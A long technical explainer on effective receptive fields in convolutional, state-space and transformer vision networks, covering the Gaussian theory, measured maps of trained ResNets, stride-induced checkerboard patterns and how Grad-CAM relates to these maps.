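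$$(1 + z + \dots + z^{k-1})^n$$

Luo and colleagues reach the same expression with a Fourier transform, where $z = e^{-i\omega}$. For kernels of size 3, the coefficients are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 with two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 with three.

The bell shape follows from the central limit theorem. Divide the row by $k^n$ so that its entries add up to 1. The entry at $t$ is now the probability that a path chosen at random ends at pixel $t$. At each layer the path shifts by 0, 1, ..., or $k-1$ positions with equal probability, and its endpoint is the sum of $n$ independent shifts. Sums of this kind approach a normal, or Gaussian, distribution as $n$ grows. The variance of a single shift is $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent shifts add, so the standard deviation of the endpoint is

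$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{20 \times 8/12} \approx 3.7$ pixels, while the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. In one dimension, the pixel at the edge of the theoretical field has a single path to the unit, and the pixel in the middle has about 377 million. The two-dimensional map is the product of a horizontal and a vertical profile. About 92 per cent of the total gradient falls within the central 15×15 pixels, which cover 13 per cent of the theoretical field's area.

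The standard deviation grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to the depth. The effective field therefore occupies a shrinking share of the theoretical one. For the four depths on Luo and colleagues' conference poster (2016), the formula gives:

| Layers of 3×3 kernels | Theoretical width | $\sigma$ | Width of $\pm 2\sigma$ as a share of the theoretical width |
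|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 66% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 26% |

Larger kernels help somewhat. Ten layers of 5×5 kernels also have a theoretical width of 41, but their standard deviation is 4.5 pixels.

The same argument works for kernels with unequal positive weights. Only the variance of a single shift changes. It is largest when all the weight is at the ends of the kernel, and even then, with kernels of size 3, $\sigma$ is 22 per cent larger than with equal weights. Luo and colleagues initialised networks with a milder version of this, using smaller random weights at the centre of each kernel and larger ones around it. In a few runs this made training 30 per cent faster, but the benefit was not always significant.

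### Random weights and the vanishing average

The weights of an untrained network are random and can have either sign. Suppose that they are independent, with mean zero and variance $C$. In one dimension, the backward step through a layer is

$$g_{p-1}(i) = \sum_{a=0}^{k-1} w_a\, g_p(i+a)$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient at layer $p$ and the positions are numbered to suit. Because each weight is zero on average and independent of the gradient it multiplies, the expected gradient is zero at every pixel. Its variance is not:

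$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{p-1}(i)] = C\sum_{a=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{Var}[g_p(i+a)]$$

Apart from the factor $C$, the variance spreads backwards exactly as the gradient did when all the weights were 1. So the Gaussian shape describes the variance of the gradient, and averaging the signed gradients over many random networks would give a map that approaches zero at every position.

Two layers with kernels of size 2 are enough to see this. Let the kernels be $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(v_1, v_2)$, with every weight set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The gradient at the three input pixels is $(w_1v_1,\; w_1v_2 + w_2v_1,\; w_2v_2)$. At the middle pixel the two terms reinforce each other half of the time and cancel the other half. The averages over all the possible weights are:

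| Quantity averaged | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gradient | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Squaring the gradients recovers the binomial row 1, 2, 1. Taking their absolute values keeps the map from vanishing but makes it flat. In deeper networks the absolute map is also bell-shaped, but wider than the squared one. At least in wide networks, the mean absolute gradient is roughly proportional to the square root of the mean square, and the square root of a Gaussian curve is a Gaussian $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. For the network with 20 layers, the absolute map would have a standard deviation of 5.2 pixels, compared with 3.7 for the squared map.

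One NIPS reviewer asked whether the figures for random networks showed variances, given that the expected gradient is zero. Luo and colleagues averaged the maps over 20 runs, but the published paper does not name the reduction. Their poster describes a pixel's impact as the "scale" of the partial derivative, so they presumably discarded the sign before averaging.

### Where the derivation breaks down

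The proof requires all layers to have the same weights, which is seldom true. This is probably the least serious problem, because some versions of the central limit theorem allow unequal steps, and the argument for random weights requires only that the variances follow the same pattern across the kernel in every layer.

Negative weights in a trained network are harder to analyze. For example, a layer with kernel (1, 1) followed by one with kernel (1, −1) gives the input gradient (1, 0, −1), up to an overall sign. The middle pixel has two paths to the unit, more than any other pixel, but their contributions cancel. Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of negative weights to future work, but report that their conclusions still hold reasonably well in practice. This is plausible for averages over many kernels, but the theorem does not guarantee it for any particular unit.

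The argument for random weights also assumes that the gradient arriving at a layer is independent of that layer's weights. This is true in a linear network but not in one with ReLUs, because a lower layer's weights help determine which ReLUs above it are on. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves that calculations based on the assumption still give the correct result for very wide random networks with standard architectures and without batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of inputs. This is good support for the argument in untrained networks, but training makes the weights of different layers depend on each other.

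Luo and colleagues assume that each ReLU is on half of the time, independently of the weights and of the gradient from above. Each layer of ReLUs then multiplies the gradient's variance by a constant. The paper gives this constant as 1/4, but it should be 1/2, the mean square of a variable that is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The error does not affect the shape of the map.

For a single image, which ReLUs are on is fixed, and the map can look quite different from a Gaussian. In *Deformable Kernels*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write the gradient at each pixel as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on and zero otherwise. They call this field "porous" because inactive pixels lie scattered among active ones. If the central unit is off, the gradient is zero everywhere. When Luo and colleagues averaged over 100 runs with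 different random weights and inputs, the maps for 20-layer ReLU networks became much more Gaussian.

Other common components change the size of the field as well as its shape. Luo and colleagues replaced three layers in a network of 15 ordinary convolutional layers with either stride-2 layers or dilated convolutions, whose kernels have gaps between the positions they cover. Both changes enlarged the ERF significantly, and the dilated version produced a rectangular field. With either component, the Gaussian shape becomes clear only in networks with many more layers.

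Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back, make the ERF smaller. In the *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016), Luo and colleagues consider a ResNet with $D$ blocks of $q$ convolutional layers each. A signal can go through or around each block, so there are $2^D$ routes. Of these, $\binom{D}{d}$ skip $d$ blocks, and each behaves like a plain network of $(D-d)q$ layers with its own Gaussian field. Routes that skip about half of the blocks are the most common, and their field is about 71 per cent ($1/\sqrt{2}$) as wide as that of the route through every block. Luo and colleagues give no closed formula for the combined width.

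### Measured growth with depth

To test the square-root law, Luo and colleagues measured the ERF of artificial networks of different depths, averaged over 20 runs. On logarithmic axes, the law predicts a slope of 0.5 for the size of the ERF and −0.5 for its share of the theoretical field. The fitted slopes were 0.56 and −0.43, so doubling the depth widened the ERF by about 47 per cent, compared with the predicted 41 per cent. The second slope follows from the first because the theoretical width grows almost exactly in proportion to the depth, so it does not confirm the law separately. The agreement is good for networks built to match the theory, but later measurements on trained networks depart from the law.

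The definition of "non-negligible" does not affect the slopes much, but it does affect the sizes. Luo and colleagues count a pixel as part of the ERF if its value exceeds 4.55 per cent of the central pixel's value, and call this a rule of two standard deviations. But a Gaussian curve is at 13.5 per cent of its peak two standard deviations from the centre, and falls to 4.55 per cent only at about 2.5. Two published ERF sizes are therefore comparable only if both use the same threshold and the same reduction. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* reports that squared gradients always show the same behaviour as absolute ones. This is plausible for how models rank, but the widths would generally differ.

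### Growth during training

Luo and colleagues also compared trained networks with their untrained versions. One was a ResNet with 17 blocks and no reduction in resolution, trained to classify the 32×32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its theoretical receptive field of 74×74 pixels is larger than the whole image. The ERF grew significantly during training, but it still did not fill the image at the end, when the network classified 89 per cent of test images correctly.

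The other network labelled the pixels of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and halved the resolution four times, which gave it a theoretical receptive field of 505×505 pixels. The diameter of its ERF grew from about 100 pixels before training to almost 150 afterwards. If the ERF is treated as a circle, it grew from about 3 to about 7 per cent of the theoretical area.

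Luo and colleagues suggest that the usual random initialisation may start networks with a field that is too small. A NIPS reviewer was less sure how to interpret the field's growth, since a network may simply need a larger field to do better at the task. The reviewer said comparing different initialisations would have been a better experiment.

Later work shows that the ERF does not always grow during training. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) describes a convolutional network that estimates radar images from satellite data. The network's ERF was most spread out before training. *OCTOPUS* (2026) describes a model that scans images in eight directions. Its ERF started out diffuse and almost uniform, then became more concentrated and developed spokes along the scanning directions.

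The training objective also affects the size of the ERF. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* compares versions of a network that put different emphasis on modelling the images and classifying them. In the versions that emphasised modelling more, the sensitivity profile was only 64 pixels wide at half its height, although the theoretical field was 538 pixels. The reductions in resolution alone would produce that width. Versions that emphasised classification more had broader fields, closer to that of an ordinary ResNet. Training probably moves the ERF towards the distances that are useful for the task, so the ERF can grow or shrink depending on its initial size.

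### Why researchers use the centre

The central unit is furthest from the borders. Convolutional networks usually surround each layer's input with zeros, called padding, to preserve the grid's size, and gradient that flows into the padding is lost. For a unit at the edge of the image, about half of the bell would lie outside. The remaining half would contain less gradient than half a Gaussian, because some paths that would otherwise have come back are lost when they enter the padding. Gao and colleagues say Luo chose the centre "to partially avoid the effects of zero padding".

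Because the position is fixed, maps from the same unit also line up across images, so one can average them without shifting them first. The average can show a shape that is hard to see in any single map.

However, the central unit is not always at the centre of the image. In a network that reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid, with padding of $(k-1)/2$ on each side at every layer, the formulas of Araujo, Norris and Sim place the receptive-field centres in each row at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. The middle one is at pixel 96, about 15 pixels from the middle of the image. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of asymmetry to the downsampling layers, where, with 224-pixel images, the kernels reach the padding on the left and top but not on the right and bottom. A slightly off-centre ERF may therefore come from the layers' strides and padding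 rather than from what the network learned.

### What the central map leaves out

An ERF map peaks in the middle because its gradient starts from the central position. Alsallakh and colleagues started instead from the sum of all positions in the last convolutional layer and set every weight in the network to 1, so the gradient counts the paths from each pixel to the whole layer. For the image classifier VGG-19 with ordinary zero padding, the resulting map is flat across the middle and falls off only near the borders. This falloff is the edge effect seen in the three-input network, compounded from layer to layer.

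Luo and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may automatically create something similar to the fovea, the part of the human retina that provides sharp vision at the centre of gaze. The comparison suits a single unit, which is most sensitive to the middle of its own field. But every position in the layer has its own bell-shaped sensitivity profile, and together these profiles cover the interior of the image evenly, so the layer as a whole does not favour the centre.

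Units away from the centre can also behave differently in ways a central map would not reveal. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7 per cent when the light fell within a certain horizontal band of the image. When they shifted the scene up or down, the detector found the light with a high score. Padding had caused the failure by distorting the features in that band.

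Measuring at several positions is one remedy. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) does this for models that predict the value of a curve at a new point from observations at other points. It averages squared gradients over 1,024 random sets of observations at each of five query points, then calculates what share of the total comes from within a distance of 1. A model can have a theoretical receptive field that covers every observation and still depend mostly on the nearby ones.

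Averaging over images can also hide how a unit's field depends on the image's content. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (*Deformable ConvNets v2*, 2018) mapped the fields of units on a small object, a large object and the background. Even in an ordinary convolutional network, whose kernels read a fixed grid of positions, the fields changed with the image. Zhu and colleagues add that the gradient at individual pixels does not reflect the structured influence of whole regions. They therefore also progressively masked the image to find the smallest region that gives nearly the same response as the full image.

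The contrast is sharper in *Adaptive Learned Image Compression with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which introduces a compression model called GLIC. Averaged over 24 photographs, GLIC's central ERF looks broader than those of earlier models, but a single photograph of parrots shows much more about how the models differ. The central point lies on the background, and a point slightly to its right lies on one of the birds. In the earlier models, the two points have similar, roughly round fields. In GLIC, the background point's field concentrates on blades of grass and largely skips the nearby parrot, while the other point's field follows the parrot's red feathers.

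## Receptive field maps of trained vision networks

The Gaussian theory of the effective receptive field describes networks with random or uniform weights. Researchers have to measure the field of a trained network, and their methods vary.

### The dead pixel test

In 2021, Kim and colleagues measured nine trained classifiers from the ResNet family, convolutional networks with skip connections. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. The input is a colour image $I$ of 224×224 pixels, and the last convolutional layer outputs a 7×7 grid $A$ with $N_c$ features at each position. The first step averages the features at the central position, (4, 4):

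$$F = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_k A_{44k}$$

One backward pass from $F$ gives a derivative for every colour value of every pixel. The second step averages the three colours:

$$G_{xy} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_z \frac{\partial F}{\partial I_{xyz}}$$

The third step keeps the positive part for each image and averages over $N$ images:

$$R_{xy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{ReLU}\big(G^{(n)}_{xy}\big)$$

Derivatives can cancel in the first two steps, as in the three-input network. $R$ therefore shows which pixels raise the average activity at the centre when they get brighter, and omits those that lower it. Kim and colleagues recommend processing one image at a time so that the positive part is taken separately for each image. Larger batches also work if the program keeps a separate gradient for each image and the images do not influence each other through batch normalisation.

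The name "dead pixel test" strictly refers to a variant that starts from the network's output class score instead of the central features. It averages saliency maps and can reveal pixels that contribute little to the output, whatever the image shows.

### Width, depth and accuracy

The nine networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues averaged the central maps over a test set of bird photographs and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to each result. Six of the networks are enough to show the pattern:

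| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Theoretical width (pixels) | Fitted horizontal $\sigma$ (pixels) | $R^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 435 | 76.5 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 96.1 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 64.8 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 971 | 60.1 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1,451 | 60.6 | 0.93 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 971 | 77.7 | 0.89 |

(The theoretical widths differ slightly from those of Araujo, Norris and Sim because the two groups used different implementations.)

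ResNet-34 has the widest measured field of all nine networks, yet it is almost three percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50. ResNet-152 is about two points more accurate than ResNet-50 and has a slightly narrower field. Across all nine, the rank correlation between accuracy and horizontal width is about −0.4, but a sample this small could produce that value even if the two were unrelated. Kim and colleagues then trained the networks further on Caltech-101, a smaller set of object photographs. ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 both reached a test accuracy of 92.7 per cent, although their fields were 78 and 58 pixels wide, respectively.

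The field also stops growing with depth. ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, so the square-root law predicts a field about 1.7 times as wide, but the measured field is 7 per cent narrower than ResNet-50's. Kim and colleagues conclude that the width saturates, though the edge of the image probably accounts for part of this. With a $\sigma$ of 60 pixels, two standard deviations on either side of the centre span 240 pixels, which is wider than the image, so the fit has to extrapolate. For ResNet-34, the image ends about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and the fit is the worst of the nine. Its field is clearly wide, but its $\sigma$ of 96 pixels is not precise.

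Kim and colleagues argue that receptive field size isn't linked to accuracy because it reflects depth and kernel size but not other design features, such as the number of parallel groups of filters. This is true of the theoretical field but doesn't fit their own measurements of the effective field. ResNeXt-101 differs from ResNet-101 mainly in having such groups, and its effective field is 29 per cent wider although the theoretical widths are identical.

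### Why stride 2 leaves a checkerboard

The measured maps also differ from a Gaussian because they contain a fine checkerboard pattern. The map that starts from the output contains one too.

The cause is a kernel of odd width that moves two positions at a time. In one dimension, a kernel of width 3 reads pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 belong to two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 belong to one. If all the weights are 1 and the backward pass starts with a 1 at every position, the gradient at the pixels alternates between 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind makes the contrast stronger:

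| Stride-2 layers passed | Kernel of width 3 | Kernel of width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2, 3, … | 4, 4, 4, 4, … |

In two dimensions, the row and column values multiply. After two layers with 3×3 kernels, one pixel can have a gradient of 1 and its diagonal neighbour a gradient of 9. Some ResNet layers also use 1×1 kernels with a stride of 2, which read only one position in four.

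Kernels of even width remove the checkerboard pattern because every pixel then falls in the same number of windows. To test this without retraining from scratch, Kim and colleagues added a row and a column of zeros to each trained kernel. The enlarged kernel initially computes the same output as the original, and further training can change the zeros. The pattern was gone after training on Caltech-101.

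Removing the uneven sensitivity lowered average test accuracy on ordinary classification by 0.8 to 1.2 points in three large networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the unevenness acts like dropout, a training technique that switches off random units to prevent over-reliance on any of them. A simpler explanation may be that the new weights started at zero and had only a small dataset to learn from.

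The result reversed on a task that depends on small details. The researchers painted an 8×8 square, either black or red, at a random place in each photograph and trained networks from scratch to tell which colour it was. ResNet-101 took an average of 28.2 epochs (passes through the training data) to exceed 90 per cent accuracy with the ordinary kernels and 10.2 with the enlarged ones. Two other networks also learned faster with the enlarged kernels. These kernels have more weights as well as more even coverage, so removing the checkerboard may not explain the whole improvement, but the experiment is decent evidence that the pattern can matter.

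The same pattern can appear in a layer influence map whenever a stride-2 layer lies between the chosen layer and the input. A pixel may look unimportant only because of its place in the grid. An easy check is to shift the image by one pixel and repeat the calculation. If the pattern stays in place instead of moving with the image, it comes from the grid.

### State-space models and the order of reading

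Convolutional fields spread outwards from the centre, but other architectures produce other shapes. A state-space model such as Mamba reads an image as a sequence of patches, usually row by row from the top left. It carries a hidden state $s$ from patch to patch. At patch $p$, the new state is the old one multiplied by a matrix $A_p$, plus a contribution from the patch's own features $x_p$:

$$s_p = A_p\,s_{p-1} + B_p\,x_p$$

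In a single forward scan, the model computes its output at patch $p$ from $s_p$, so this output depends only on patch $p$ and the patches before it. The derivative of the output at the central position with respect to any later patch is therefore exactly zero, whatever the weights.

*SF-Mamba* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses squared gradients to compare the receptive fields of its own model and MambaVision. For the method, it cites Luo and colleagues and *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), a paper on convolutional networks with very large kernels. MambaVision combines convolutions, forward Mamba scans and attention, which lets every patch draw on every other. The gradients are taken from an intermediate layer, after the convolutions and two Mamba blocks but before any attention. At that layer, the receptive field of MambaVision's central position extends into the lower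 part of the image only as far as the convolutions allow.

SF-Mamba adds an extra token at each end of the sequence and swaps the two between blocks. The last token has had access to the whole image, so moving it to the front gives the earlier patches a summary of the later ones. The resulting receptive field at the centre covers the areas above and below with similar strength. An intermediate layer is a good place to measure this because the attention layers that follow can carry information backwards in both models and hide the difference between them.

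The paper describes its maps as the gradient of the output features with respect to the central pixel. Such maps would show where the central pixel has an effect, which for a forward scan is the lower part of the image. The paper reports the opposite pattern, so its maps presumably show the usual quantity, the gradient of the central features with respect to every pixel.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, used a different method to compare five networks. A grid with an even number of positions has no single central position, so they used the central 2×2 block. They summed its positive features, backpropagated, kept the positive gradients, summed these over colours and averaged the results over 50,000 images of 512×512 pixels. ResNet-50 had a small field. The fields of the transformer DeiT-S and of ViT³-S were also concentrated near the centre, while that of the state-space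 model Vim-S was strongly directional. Their own model, VisionHOPE, which scans the image in four directions, had a field that spread broadly around a clear central peak.

The backward pass started at the second processing block of each network, which makes the comparison with ResNet-50 uninformative. At that depth, the theoretical field of ResNet-50 is 27 pixels wide if "block" means a residual block, and still less than 100 pixels wide if it means a whole stage. The architecture alone guarantees a small field in a 512-pixel image. A transformer can use the entire image from its first attention layer, so the concentrated field of DeiT-S reflects something the network learned.

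### A transformer's field, layer by layer

Attention has no distance limit, so a transformer's receptive fields can in principle be equally wide at every layer. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested whether training makes these fields grow from layer to layer, as they do in the visual systems of newborn animals. They trained small vision transformers on simulated retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. The models were trained to produce similar features for images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other.

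At each layer they took a central block of 3×3 or 4×4 patches, averaged the features over patches and feature dimensions, backpropagated, and took absolute values. They measured the size of the field by its spatial variance. If the map $g$ is scaled to add up to 1, and $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is its centre of mass, the size is

$$\sum_{x,y} \big[(x-\bar x)^2 + (y-\bar y)^2\big]\, g_{xy}$$

Receptive field size grew across layers in the trained models, and it grew more in models trained on more waves. It hardly grew in untrained models or in models given the same images in scrambled order. The scrambled condition is the most convincing comparison because it removes only the images' smooth sequence.

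The choice of starting signal is less convincing. Averaging over feature dimensions keeps only the mean, which layer normalisation removes at the start of each block in a standard vision transformer. If the models follow that design, the maps trace a quantity that no later block uses. The widening may well be real, since the same attention layers carry both the mean and the other feature components across the image. Giving the feature dimensions random signs before averaging would be an easy way to test this.

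Spatial variance is also very sensitive to faint, distant gradients. A Gaussian field with a $\sigma$ of 5 pixels has a variance of 50. If a tenth of the total gradient is spread evenly over the 64×64 image, the variance rises to about 113, although the central peak keeps the same width. An increase in variance can therefore come from a wider peak or a stronger background.

### Targets away from the centre

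*WovenAnchor Matcher* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses five targets, one at the centre and one near each corner. Its network finds matching points in two photographs of the same scene. One component scans the feature grid horizontally, then scans the result vertically. The paper compares this component with a version that runs the two scans separately and adds their outputs.

For a target $t$, they differentiated the length of the update $\Delta_t$ that a block adds to the features there, and took the L2 norm over the features at each source position $p$:

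$$E_t(p) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \lVert \Delta_t \rVert_2}{\partial X_p} \right\rVert_2$$

By the chain rule, the starting signal is $\Delta_t / \lVert\Delta_t\rVert_2$, the unit vector in the update's direction. An input that changes the update's direction but not its length therefore gets a value of zero. For the central features (3, 1) of the three-input network, this signal gives (0.63, 1.26, 0), whereas the mean absolute derivative gives the first two frames equal values.

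With the consecutive scans, the field was a compact two-dimensional region above and to the left of the target, whereas with separate scans it had ridges along the target's row and column. The same contrast appeared in both blocks of the network and in both image pairs that Li and colleagues show. The field's direction is the reason to examine targets away from the centre as well. A central target has about a quarter of the grid above and to its left as available context, while a target near the top left corner has almost none.

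The gradients go back only as far as the block's input, a grid of features at one eighth of the image's resolution. Each of those features already depends on a patch of pixels, so the maps show only what a single block adds to the network's receptive field.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, reduced the comparison between positions to a single number. Let $\mathrm{ERF}(p)$ be the mean absolute derivative of output position $p$ over all $hw$ input pixels:

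$$\mathrm{ERF}(p) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial X^{\text{out}}_p}{\partial X^{\text{in}}_{ij}}\right|$$

Their measure is $\mathrm{ERF}(\text{centre}) - \mathrm{ERF}(\text{corner})$. It compares total sensitivity, regardless of the field's shape. A plot that scales each map to its own maximum loses this information. Many photographs have the object in the middle, so a large difference suggests that the network responds more to objects than to backgrounds.

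In ordinary classifiers, across eight combinations of dataset and network, the centre value minus the corner value ranged from −0.03 to 0.27, so the corner was often about as sensitive as the centre. Nieradzik and colleagues then changed the networks to average only the $k$ highest values in each class's map, and added a penalty that pushes the map towards zero. The differences rose to between 0.24 and 0.53. Most of the increase came from the corners, whose average value fell from 0.34 to 0.10, while the centre rose only from 0.41 to 0.50, so a central map alone would have missed most of the effect.

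The ordinary and modified networks are not perfectly comparable. The ordinary ones output a 7×7 grid with up to 1,280 features per position, and the modified ones output a 56×56 grid with one feature per class. The method adds the derivatives over features before taking absolute values, so the amount that cancels may differ between them. An independent test gave a result consistent with the maps. Nieradzik and colleagues made small adversarial changes, designed to cause errors, to either the bird or the background in photographs of birds. In ResNet-18, the success rate was higher for changes to the bird than for changes to the background, by 2.2 percentage points before the modification and 6.5 points after it.

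### Which maps can be compared

Each of these papers compares networks with a single recipe, but the recipes have little in common:

| Source | Backward pass starts from | Gradient taken to | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mean feature at the centre of the last layer | Pixels | Positive part for each image |
| Yoshimura and colleagues | Centre of an intermediate layer, and of the whole model | Pixels | Squares |
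| Peng and colleagues | Positive features in the central 2×2 block, second processing block | Pixels | Positive part |
| Pandey and colleagues | Mean feature of a central block of patches, every layer | Pixels | Absolute value |
| Li and colleagues | Length of one block's update at five positions | The block's input | L2 norm, logarithmic scale |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | Summed features at the centre and a corner | Pixels | Mean absolute value over the image |

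Two of them include ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues measured its last layer and found a field that nearly fills a 224-pixel image, while Peng and colleagues measured an early layer and found a small field, so the results don't conflict. Readers can't rank SF-Mamba against VisionHOPE by the apparent breadth of their fields, because squaring a Gaussian map makes it narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and taking the positive part does not.

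The colour scale can matter even more. On a linear scale, a Gaussian becomes hard to see at about 5 per cent of its peak, which is 2.4 standard deviations from the centre. The logarithmic scale used by Li and colleagues extends to a millionth of the peak, or 5.3 standard deviations, so the same field would appear to cover more than four times the area.

Taking a logarithm of the map also changes measures of its size. One such measure, which doesn't require fitting a Gaussian, is the area of the smallest central square that holds a fixed share of the map's total, divided by the area of the image. In the one-dimensional map (1, 10, 100, 10, 1), the middle pixel holds 82 per cent of the total. If each value $g$ becomes $\log_{10}(1+g)$, the middle pixel holds only 43 per cent, and the central window that contains half of the total grows from one pixel to three. The result after the logarithm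 also depends on the overall size of the gradients. Dividing the original map by 100 before taking the logarithm raises the middle pixel's share to 77 per cent, so a network with larger gradients can appear to have a wider field even if the shape is identical.

### Does a wider field improve accuracy?

The nine ResNets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the receptive field. Experiments that change one component come closer. Yoshimura and colleagues' token swap raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.2 to 81.0 per cent in a version of MambaVision without attention. In the full model, adding the tokens without swapping them did not improve accuracy, so the gain apparently comes from the new route for information. Access to the missing half of the image helps, at least when the network cannot get it another way.

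Enlarging the receptive field further does not reliably improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced their consecutive scans with self-attention, which connects every position to every other, the score for estimating camera position fell from 66.1 to 64.8. Using four separate scans in different directions instead gave 65.3. Seven training runs of the original design scored between 65.8 and 66.4, so both drops are probably real. He and Wang (2024), in *Mamba meets crack segmentation*, added two existing Mamba modules to a network that outlines cracks in roads and steel. They argue that Mamba provides a global receptive field, but these two modules did not consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

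Two networks can have nearly the same field measurements but different accuracy. Nieradzik and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on bird photographs with their full method and another with only the penalty on the last layer. The first had a centre value of 0.534, a corner value of 0.005 and an accuracy of 69 per cent. The second had values of 0.514 and 0.002 but an accuracy of 63 per cent. An unmodified ResNet-18 also reached 69 per cent, with a much smaller difference between centre and corner. On birds with replaced backgrounds, the unmodified network scored 46.8 per cent and the full-method network scored 52.0. The distribution of sensitivity across positions may therefore be a better guide to accuracy on images with unfamiliar backgrounds than to accuracy on familiar images.

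## Grad-CAM: gradients from a class score

A receptive field map shows which pixels affect a unit, whether or not the network's output depends on that unit. Grad-CAM starts from the score for a chosen class, finds the positions in a hidden layer that support that class, and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, and many later methods build on it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that develop or test maps of this kind.

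### From a score to a heatmap

Write $A^k_p$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ of the chosen layer, and $S$ for the class score. The program runs the image through the network, gives the chosen class a starting gradient of 1 and every other class 0, and backpropagates only as far as the layer. It then averages the derivatives of each channel over the layer's $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}$$

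Each channel now has a single weight, which is positive if strengthening the channel would raise the score on average. The value of the map at a position is the weighted sum of the activations there, with negative totals replaced by zero:

$$L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big)$$

The last step enlarges this grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells. *Grad-CAM* normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its features are the most class-specific and still have a location. In the image classifier VGG-16, that layer has 14×14 positions, so each cell covers about 16×16 pixels of a 224×224-pixel image.

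The averaging comes from an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM. CAM works only for networks that average each channel over all positions (global average pooling) and then apply one linear layer with weights $w_k$. Leaving out the constant bias, the score of such a network is

$$S = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \sum_k w_k A^k_p$$

The inner sum on the right is position $p$'s contribution to the score, apart from the constant $Z$. In these networks the derivative with respect to $A^k_p$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging doesn't change it, and Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM map. In other networks the derivatives vary from position to position, and the average discards that variation.

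### Why Grad-CAM drops negative values

The ReLU removes positions where the features lower the class score on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these positions probably belong to other classes. For example, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the cat may lower the score for "dog". When the researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the gradients before the ReLU gives a map of the regions that lower the class score.

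It makes sense for Grad-CAM to keep only the positive part, since negative values count against the class. A layer influence map has no class, so keeping the magnitude is reasonable there.

The order of operations matters here too, because Grad-CAM applies its ReLU to the sum over channels, after positive and negative contributions have cancelled. Taking the absolute value of each derivative before averaging reduced the box-drawing error slightly, to 58.19 per cent. This should be a serious mistake, since it treats a channel that lowers the score as support for the class, but the test hardly penalises it because, as *Grad-CAM* points out, most of the test images contain only one class.

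### What lies before and after the layer

Cut the network at the chosen layer, and let $h$ be all the features there. The chain rule splits the gradient of the score with respect to the input $x$ into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}}_{\text{after the layer}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}}_{\text{before the layer}}$$

Each of the three kinds of map uses a different part of this product:

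| | Layer influence map | Grad-CAM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiates | The layers before | The layers after | The whole network |
| Multiplies by activations | No | Yes | No |
| Values belong to | Input positions | Layer positions, then enlarged | Input positions |

Replacing the classifier on top of the layer with one for different labels changes the Grad-CAM map but not a layer influence map with a fixed starting signal. Grad-CAM needs only the features and the layers that follow, so it could produce its 14×14 grid from stored features, without the image or the earlier layers. A bright cell's position in the grid is its only link to the pixels beneath it.

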